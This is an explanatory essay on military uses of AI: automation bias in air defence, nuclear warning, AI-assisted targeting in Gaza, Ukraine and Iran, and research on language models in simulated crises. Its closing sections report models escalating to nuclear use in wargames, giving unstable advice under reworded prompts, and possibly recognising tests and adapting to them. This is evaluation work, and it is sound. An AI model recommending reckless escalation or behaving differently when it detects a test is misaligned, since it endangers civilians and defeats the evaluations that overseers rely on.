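The Army had also taught its crews to trust the system. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures, according to CSET. Army guidance made automatic mode the default. Training relied on "rote drills", and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to crews' confidence. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system required a person's approval, and the person gave it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and wrote CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, concluded that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

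Patriot's record also shows how false alarms can make up a large share of launches even when the error rate is low. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and Patriot shot down two allied aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But Patriot had few real targets, and Breaking Defense reported that two of its 11 launches, nearly one in five, hit allied aircraft.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. According to CSET, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. CSET adds that the Navy, unlike the Army, trained its crews to rely on their own judgement more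 than on the system.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as an example of people distrusting a correct machine, but the crew could equally have misread it. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive altitude readings during a battle. If misreading was the problem, telling crews to trust Aegis more would have done little good, and a clearer display might have saved the airliner.

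On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported five American missiles on their way. The cause was sunlight reflected from clouds. Scharre's *Army of None* describes how tense the moment was, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. Rodriguez notes that protocol required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack to his superiors. He reported a malfunction instead. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellite software used neither piece of information.

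Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. That is hard to know, because his superiors would also have seen that the radars showed nothing, though they would have had only minutes to weigh this. Petrov's judgement is a strong argument for keeping people in nuclear warning, but the Vincennes is a reason not to assume that a person under fire will judge better than the system.

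### Do people trust machines too much?

People may rely too much on machines, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which they call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

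They did so 23% of the time. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with no background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants also followed an adviser more often when they were told it had been extensively tested.

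But changing an answer can be reasonable. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, and someone who does barely better than guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about who relies on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues measured errors more directly by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI disagreed with their first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated error rates of 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, so cadets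 were better than the public at resisting wrong advice but no better at accepting correct advice.

These results suggest that training can reduce over-trust, though they probably understate the problem for a missile crew. The advice in the experiment was often wrong, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found people make more errors of over-trust when automation is almost always right. A Patriot operator may see hundreds of correct classifications before the first dangerous mistake. Commanders could insert false targets into training without warning, so crews regularly practise catching errors.

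### Cyber defence

People have the least time to decide when an attack comes through computer networks, because it can cross the world in a fraction of a second. As of late 2026, both attackers and defenders use AI agents. Defenders use them to search code for flaws, write patches, sort alerts and disconnect infected machines.

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled the question in 2019 and found, in Grauer's summary, that growing investment in cyber weapons helps attackers first and defenders later. For example, suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which average 100p(1 − p). That is 9 flaws when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and 9 when p is 0.9. If AI helps both sides find nearly every flaw, the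 defender benefits.

But this assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds before an attack. If it repairs only half of them in time, the attacker has about 50 usable flaws when p is 0.9. Armed forces often run old software on ships and weapons that they cannot easily take out of service, so AI that finds flaws faster may hurt them until they learn to install repairs faster.

Faster repairs also carry risks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent customers an update meant to help detect new attacks. A fault in the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An enemy could also exploit automatic responses. If a defence program disconnects any radar station that seems to have an intruder, an attacker may only need to fake an intrusion to get the station disconnected.

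Disconnecting an infected computer is usually worth automating because someone can soon reconnect it. Automatic counterattacks are much harder to justify. Attackers often work through hijacked computers in other countries, so a program that struck back by itself could hit a hospital in a neutral state.

### Nuclear warning

A false alarm about nuclear attack could do more harm than any other error in this field. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train AI warning software on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones. An enemy might also hack the software or feed it false signals. If governments trusted the software enough to remove watch officers, nobody in Petrov's position would be left to question its warnings. Pledges to keep people in control of launch decisions would not solve this, because a president could still base the final decision on a false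 warning.

Fear of losing a conventional war could add to the pressure. A government that expects to lose quickly to an AI-equipped enemy might plan to launch its nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, before the enemy's weapons arrive, or authorize local commanders in advance to launch them. Horowitz expects these risks to be greatest when a country doubts its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues likewise think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

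During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system that used no machine learning and is often called the "dead hand". Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, it would look for signs of a nuclear attack and then try to reach the General Staff. If it got no response, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack.

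Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if an attack destroys the capital can wait to see whether a warning is real. But the system would have had to distinguish a nuclear attack from an accident or a communications failure when its commanders might have been unable to correct it.

Horowitz also describes how AI could make nuclear warning safer. Faster detection could "buy back time" for leaders to think carefully. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If confirming an attack takes 10 minutes and sending orders takes 5, leaders have 15 minutes to decide. Cutting confirmation to 5 minutes gives them 20. Armed forces also want weapons that work, and leaders rarely want to give up control over nuclear war, so both have strong reasons not to automate recklessly. Horowitz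 acknowledges that there is too little evidence to tell which effect will be larger.

The case for using software to gain time to decide seems stronger in long-range missile warning than in ship defence, because the flight time of long-range missiles has changed little since the 1960s. An attacker cannot easily offset the minutes that better software saves, although missiles fired from nearby submarines or flying below radar coverage leave less warning. The larger danger is that governments will trust new software too soon. They could limit that risk by using AI to check satellite warnings against radar and other independent sensors, and by letting watch officers see the raw data and report malfunctions freely.

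## What AI-assisted targeting has done in recent wars

The staff who plan air strikes use AI mainly to find more targets with fewer people. They usually have hours or days to plan, unlike a ship's crew, which automates its defences because a missile may leave it only seconds to act. Israel used AI to find targets on a large scale in Gaza, and the United States did so in Iran, while Russia and Ukraine use AI mostly to steer drones. Much of the evidence comes from the armed forces, companies that sell the software, or officers who spoke anonymously.

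### From sensor data to a strike order

The American Maven Smart System is the best documented. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished documents from the main contractor, Palantir, it works roughly like this:

1. Maven collects data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources. In 2024 US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, connected it to 179 of them.
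2. Image-recognition software finds possible targets and draws a yellow box around each. Analysts confirm or correct the labels.
3. A user picks a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
4. The user orders the strike in the same program and watches the result on live surveillance.

According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system can then review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

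People can catch a mistake when they confirm the label, choose the target or order the strike, but none of these steps requires them to recheck the original intelligence. An analyst can correctly confirm that a yellow box contains a walled compound without learning that the compound is now a school.

AI-assisted targeting requires far less labour. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. These figures measure speed and give little indication of how often the targets were correct. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but offers no error rates to support this.

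### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to strike and, reportedly, one called Lavender to mark people. Supporters and critics agree that the Gospel is fast. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, as saying that the military sometimes used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based targeting centre produced 100 a day in 2021. The military also says the Gospel reduces civilian casualties. Critics call the system unproven, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

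Lavender is more disputed. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the software gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found 90% correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without checking the reasons for each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Two said that in the first weeks the army allowed each strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

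The IDF, Israel's military, denies most of this. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

Part of that denial is hard to believe. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that in February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch thinks this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. It is much harder to establish how carefully people checked the results, because the military cites what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did.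 Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the two accounts partly agree, and that the dispute is about what happened after the software had "a first look".

There is therefore good evidence that a scoring tool exists. The reports of 20-second checks come from consistent but anonymous testimony, which Fortune (2024) said it could not verify. The evidence for the 10% error rate is weaker still, because it comes from an internal sample that no outsider has examined.

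The error rate would also depend on the threshold. One officer said that on days with too few targets they attacked people with lower scores, under pressure from superiors to "bring us more targets". Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members, in a population of 2.3 million. If the software correctly marked 27,000 of them, it could wrongly mark only 3,000 of the other 2.27 million people, or about one in 750, for 90% of the list to be right. If, at a lower threshold, it correctly marked 28,500 members but also marked one non-member in 100, the list would gain 1,500 members and almost 20,000 other people, and about 44% of the names would be wrong. The officers said that lowering the threshold did add police and civil defence workers to the list.

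If the checks were as short as the officers said, the army could have made them longer and still used the software. Two hundred analysts spending an hour on each name could have checked all 37,000 in less than five weeks, and Kochavi said the targeting centre had hundreds of staff. The staff had other work too, but the army could have struck fewer people while they caught up.

One officer defended the system by saying he trusted statistics more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. The comparison is fair, since angry and exhausted people also choose targets badly. However, the system produced 37,000 names, which a few grieving soldiers could not have done.

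### Drones that steer themselves in Ukraine

In Ukraine, a pilot usually still chooses the target. The pilot steers a small explosive drone using video from its camera, but jamming often cuts the connection before the drone arrives. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. With newer software, the pilot marks the target on the screen, and the drone uses that image to keep flying towards it after the connection fails. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that a pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away without this software.

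Jamming makes this software worth buying even if it works only moderately well. One Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, steers a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres and costs about $100, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, which relies on information from the module's developers. If a $500 drone hits 40% of the time, each hit costs $1,250 on average. Adding the module raises the drone's price to $600, but lowers the cost per hit if the drone then hits more than 48% of the time.

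Trench Art reports that such guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026. Russia has it too. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers announced in May 2025 the serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator chooses.

A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting software told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw" and handled moving vehicles badly. He expected more use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no one can jam.

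Autonomy is growing. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russian attack drones since November 2025, and that some systems could pick out individual soldiers. The Norwegian journalist Valle reported in June 2026 that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch of the flight (*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

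Even if a person chooses every target, the situation can change before the drone arrives. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres and 90 seconds to cover 2.5 km. Mex said he could mark a car from 2 or 3 km away. Handing over control earlier makes jamming less of a problem, but it also leaves more time in which a soldier could surrender or a civilian could walk up and nobody could call off the drone.

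### American operations in 2026

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that his forces used AI and said it cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds. According to DefenseScoop, he added that humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot.

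How much difference AI made is less clear. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. Unnamed sources told The Washington Post that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built in, suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. According to The Decoder, The Guardian reported that the system also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes. American planners had prepared for war with Iran for decades, so they may have chosen many of the first day's targets by older methods.

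On that first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. According to Klare's account of Central Command's preliminary assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school, and it had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame and that the cause was "human error in wartime".

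Both explanations can be true, because an outdated map is a human error, but someone needs time to notice it. If checking a target against recent images takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or 25 hours for each member of a 20-person team. A military that uses AI to replace most of its targeting staff loses the people who could do those checks. It could avoid missing such errors by checking targets before a war, or by keeping the staff to check them.

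AI has also caused trouble earlier in the process, in intelligence reporting. CNN's sources said that in spring 2026 US Special Operations Command produced an intelligence report, partly written with AI, that wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American aircraft were already in the air to support an operation against the ship when further checks exposed the error. An armed boarding of a Chinese ship on false grounds could have started a serious crisis. The US military also reportedly used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, early in 2026, but the reports don't specify how.

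### More precise strikes or more strikes?

Civilian deaths from air strikes equal the number of strikes times the average number of civilians killed per strike. Suppose a military makes 1,000 strikes that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, killing 400 in total. Then suppose AI halves the deaths per strike to 0.2, but also makes targets so much easier to find that commanders order 3,000 strikes. These strikes kill 600 civilians, 50% more than before. If deaths per strike halve, total deaths fall only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

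The wars in Gaza give some idea of how the number of strikes changes with AI-assisted targeting. The Gaza figures below come from +972 Magazine, and the Iran figure comes from the White House.

| War | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
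| Gaza, first 35 days from October 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
| Iran, 2026 (American strikes) | 13,000 | 38 | 342 |

Israel already had AI tools for finding targets in 2021, but the number it struck per day was within the range of its earlier wars. The rate tripled only after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when Israel set out to destroy Hamas, so AI alone does not explain the increase. But intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value after striking 100 to 200 a day for a few weeks. AI probably removed that limit when the government wanted to strike far more.

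Deaths per target did not fall either. The 2014 war killed about 2,250 Palestinians, or about 0.4 per target struck. By 11 November 2023, the new war had killed 11,078, or about 0.7 per target. AI did not necessarily make strikes deadlier, because these counts include militants and people who died in ground fighting, and Israel had also loosened its rules on civilian deaths. But the rise does show that AI targeting doesn't guarantee more careful strikes. An attack can be very deadly even when its target is located precisely. The New York Times reported that Israel used AI to analyse phone calls and find the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari, and the strikes that killed him also killed more than 125 civilians.

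Israel's estimates of civilian harm could also be wrong. Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. Its population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza matched a ten-year-old census. The military tracked mobile phones to see who had left, but it could mistake a house for empty if the family inside had no charged phone.

The case for AI targeting is stronger if it shortens wars. If a military strikes three times as many targets a day but wins in a third of the time, the number of strikes stays the same, so halving the deaths per strike halves the total deaths from strikes. Accurate strikes can also replace artillery fire that would have destroyed a whole street. However, the war in Gaza was not short, and nobody knows how long the Iran campaign would have taken without Maven.

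To settle which effect is larger, researchers would need a record of each strike showing whether AI proposed the target, how long people checked it, which weapon they used and how many civilians died. They would also need to estimate how many strikes commanders would have ordered without AI. Only part of this information is public. The monitoring group Airwars investigates individual strikes, such as one on 25 October 2023 that killed at least 18 members of the Alwan family in northern Gaza, but only the armed forces know which of them began with an AI recommendation. The Pentagon could compare units that adopted Maven early with units that adopted it later, and publish the results without revealing individual targets.

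### How wars feed the competition

Wars give developers data that they cannot get in peacetime. Guidance software learns to recognise tanks under nets or in smoke from pictures of them, and Ukraine's drones record huge numbers of such pictures. Ukraine and Palantir have set up the Brave1 Dataroom, a project to build AI from the country's combat data. States that are not at war have a reason to send equipment to countries that are, because its use there can produce this kind of data.

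Combat also helps sell products. On 9 March, nine days after the first strikes on Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a "program of record", a formal programme in the Pentagon's budget. The department then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, according to CSIS. Feinberg's stated reason was a long-standing plan to connect the forces' command systems, so the war may only have hastened his decision.

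Armed groups copy methods they see others use. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared. Kempkey and colleagues also note that human skill has spread so far, but AI knowledge has not. Cheap guidance modules could change that because they automate part of the pilot's work.

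Their broader concern is that small wars make a war between great powers more likely. They model the direct route as the rate of smaller wars multiplied by the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that de-escalation then fails. They assign no numbers. For illustration, if there were 20 wars a decade, with 30% drawing in rival powers, a 10% chance of escalation pressure and a 5% chance that de-escalation fails, the expected number of great-power wars would be 0.03 per decade. If AI left less time for diplomacy and raised the chance that de-escalation fails to 10%, the expected number would double.

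A second model covers indirect effects. It multiplies the normal rate of great-power crises, and the chance that a crisis leads to war, by a factor for how much smaller wars destabilise relations (1 means no effect). This model covers the testing of AI weapons in combat, which can alarm rivals who are not involved in the war. Kempkey and colleagues point out that 2024 had 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

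The Cold War is evidence against a high risk of escalation, since none of its dozens of proxy wars became a war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that leaders averted this because they had communication channels and hours to decide, which AI could erode. The Cold War record is also too short to rule out a serious risk. If each of 40 proxy wars had a 2% chance of escalating, there would be a 45% chance that none did. But the record is equally consistent with a risk close to zero, and great powers often use proxies precisely to avoid fighting each other.

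Kempkey and colleagues judge it likely that more small wars would make a great-power war more probable, though they say the direct effect may be small. Their probability ratings express confidence in the direction of an effect, not its size. They are least sure whether small wars make people more likely to lose control of advanced AI, and they leave that question for further research. Their study is therefore useful for understanding how harm could spread from small wars, but not for deciding how much a government should spend on preventing it.

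### Faster targeting and larger stockpiles

A military benefits from a longer target list only if it has enough weapons to strike the targets. *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that states with fast targeting will therefore want more missiles and drones, and more factories to replace them. For example, a country planning for a 90-day war with two missiles per target needs 18,000 missiles if its staff can find 100 targets a day. If AI raises that to 340 a day, roughly the American rate in Iran, it needs 61,200. A rival that sees the larger stockpile has reason to build more missiles, decoys and shelters. The article predicts similar pressure on countries with small nuclear arsenals, which may fear that AI will help an enemy find their mobile launchers.

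After the Iran war, the US Navy asked for a 1,200% increase in Tomahawk cruise missile production, according to the same article, which acknowledges that there is no evidence AI caused the demand. Any long air campaign uses up missiles, and the Navy would also want more for a possible war with China.

Missile shortages also limit the harm that AI targeting can do. Once a military runs low on missiles, better software only lengthens its list of targets, and commanders have a reason to save their missiles for the most important ones. Cheap drones weaken that restraint. If the Pentagon buys hundreds of thousands of them, as it plans to, its commanders will be able to strike many targets that would not have been worth a Tomahawk missile.

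## How language models behave in simulated crises

Armed forces that already use AI to find targets also want it to help with planning and advice. A language model, a program such as GPT or Claude that has learned to write from huge amounts of text, can read thousands of reports and draft several plans in the time a staff officer takes to draft one. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual arguments for using such models: they decide faster than people, take in more information and may be less emotional. In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing five language models on military planning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to link the armed forces' sensors and command systems, including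 nuclear command and control, and to use AI to help commanders make sense of the data.

Planners could also use models as players in wargames, exercises in which people act as leaders in an invented conflict. Games with human experts are expensive and slow to arrange, while a model can play hundreds of games.

Researchers cannot start a real crisis to test a language model as an adviser, so they simulate one. They can then see what the model chooses under conditions they control and how its choice changes when they alter one condition, but the simulation cannot measure how likely a war is.

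### Five models as national leaders

In each game, Rivera and colleagues had one language model run all eight invented countries, loosely based on real ones, for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten games that started with an invasion, ten that started with a cyberattack and ten with a neutral start.

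The researchers scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models initially escalated, even from the neutral start. They also tended to build up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. From the neutral start, about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear strikes, an average of 1.2 per game, since the eight countries together took almost 600 actions per game. The share was 7% for GPT-4-Base, which once explained a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

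The scoring makes escalation easier to find because posturing counts for +4 and de-escalation for −2, so a country that does one of each gets a positive score. Some countries also had goals that invite conflict, such as regaining old territory by force, and no people played the same game for comparison. The models are long out of date, but the contrast with GPT-4-Base may still matter because it suggests that safety training restrains a model and that anyone who removes it could end up with a much more dangerous adviser.

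### Models compared with human experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise a US president during a simulated standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the first move, teams set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams in the same game, 80 times for each set-up.

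The researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed some real differences. The models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

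When the researchers added to the briefing that the president's priorities were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices. A planner who used these models to compare cautious and reckless leaders might therefore get the same answer for both.

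After a de-escalatory first move, 65% of the human expert teams still did something aggressive in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models. The human figure could plausibly be from 50% to 78%, so the gap with GPT-4 may be due to chance. The study covers only one scenario, and the models' task was to imitate people, not to give good advice.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

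In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other, and themselves, as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides declared an intention, which they were free not to follow, and chose one of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. That figure seems to include some higher levels that involve only threats, so actual use may have been slightly less common. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

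The game's rules explain some of this behavior. The side that escalates further gains territory, and enough territory wins the game, so a model trying to win has little reason to concede. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but two of those came from a rule that sometimes replaces a player's nuclear move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a nuclear campaign in one of those two cases and a final warning before an attack in the other.

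GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. It won six of eight games against other models when there was a deadline, after losing all four without one, and the highest level it typically reached rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that came with them. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, which is close to an instruction to attack. But GPT-5.2 also reached the level of nuclear use in both of its games about mining rights, where the only pressure came from a 15-turn limit and a winner-take-all rule.

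### Whether to limit autonomous weapons

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short dilemmas, many of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. In each dilemma, two copies of the same model each chose one of two actions. The pairs reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time.

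In one scenario, the defence minister of a mid-sized country must choose between deploying autonomous weapons rapidly and accepting verifiable limits on them, while a rival faces the same choice. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so each country does worst if it alone accepts limits. Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

Claude's answer is better for the two countries together, but it isn't necessarily better advice for the minister, because if the rival had consulted Grok, Claude's country would have ended up with its worst outcome. The scenario is also unclear about the most important point, whether violations would be detected. It describes the limits as verifiable but also includes the concern that the rival will "quietly accelerate", and a minister would want to know how soon inspectors could catch that.

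GPT-5.1 wrote the dilemmas and judged which were good enough to keep. Two people checked a sample of 30 and mostly agreed on which game each represented. The benchmark is therefore a fairly good measure of whether a model cooperates in a given type of game, but weaker evidence of whether real disputes over weapons have that structure.

### What changes the answers

GPT-5.2 was tested in two further studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the set-up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models about 151 expert-written nuclear policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model, including GPT-5.2, recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

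In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game against a country that could not retaliate. Each model answered 30 times per condition on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (launch). GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every condition. Launching always wins this game and carries no penalty, so the result shows that GPT-5.2 will choose the winning move under such rules, but not that it would recommend a strike on a country that could retaliate.

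Smaller changes can matter too:

| Change | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with the options reshuffled | Jensen and colleagues | All five answers agree on only 43% of escalation prompts |
| Advise North Korea instead of the United States | Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear threats or use rise from 10% to 31% of answers |
| Add sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a strategic nuclear strike | Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear threats or use rise by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models |
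| Tell Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese instead of English | Touchent | Launches fall from 93% to 37% when victory is already certain |
| State the payoffs as numbers | Cobben and colleagues | The best joint outcome becomes 11 points less common in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken |

Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since North Korea's position differs from America's and, as Jensen and colleagues point out, some states do threaten early nuclear use. It is harder to justify a model changing its advice about the same war because it is reasoning in Japanese. Even the instruction to reason in English affected the results, since Sonnet launched in only 40% of runs without it.

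For a military user, the most important result is probably that models sometimes answered the same prompt differently, because an officer may ask only once. In 24% of escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation comes from a setting that a military could turn down, but more consistent advice would not be better advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

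The order of the options had little effect on escalation choices, with models picking each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time. Order mattered more in other tasks, such as arms control, where Llama 4 chose whichever option came second 65% of the time. Labels could also influence a model's choices, so Payne described the actions in words and hid their numerical levels.

It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is in a game. Touchent reports that several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike but answered when the same decision was a move in a board game. However, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change when they stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing. Cobben and colleagues used another model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognised a test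 and adapted to it. The search found such signs in 0.34% of cases, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

### Games are not war, and advisers do not command

A model may treat a simulated crisis as a game, just as people drop nuclear weapons in video games without wanting to do so in life. That is a good reason not to read Payne's 95% as a forecast. It is a weaker defence of using the models, because if behaviour in games is poor evidence of behaviour in real crises, then restraint in a game is no evidence of safety either. Comparisons under the same rules are more informative than the totals, because the games leave out the same things for a model that reasons in English as for one that reasons in Japanese.

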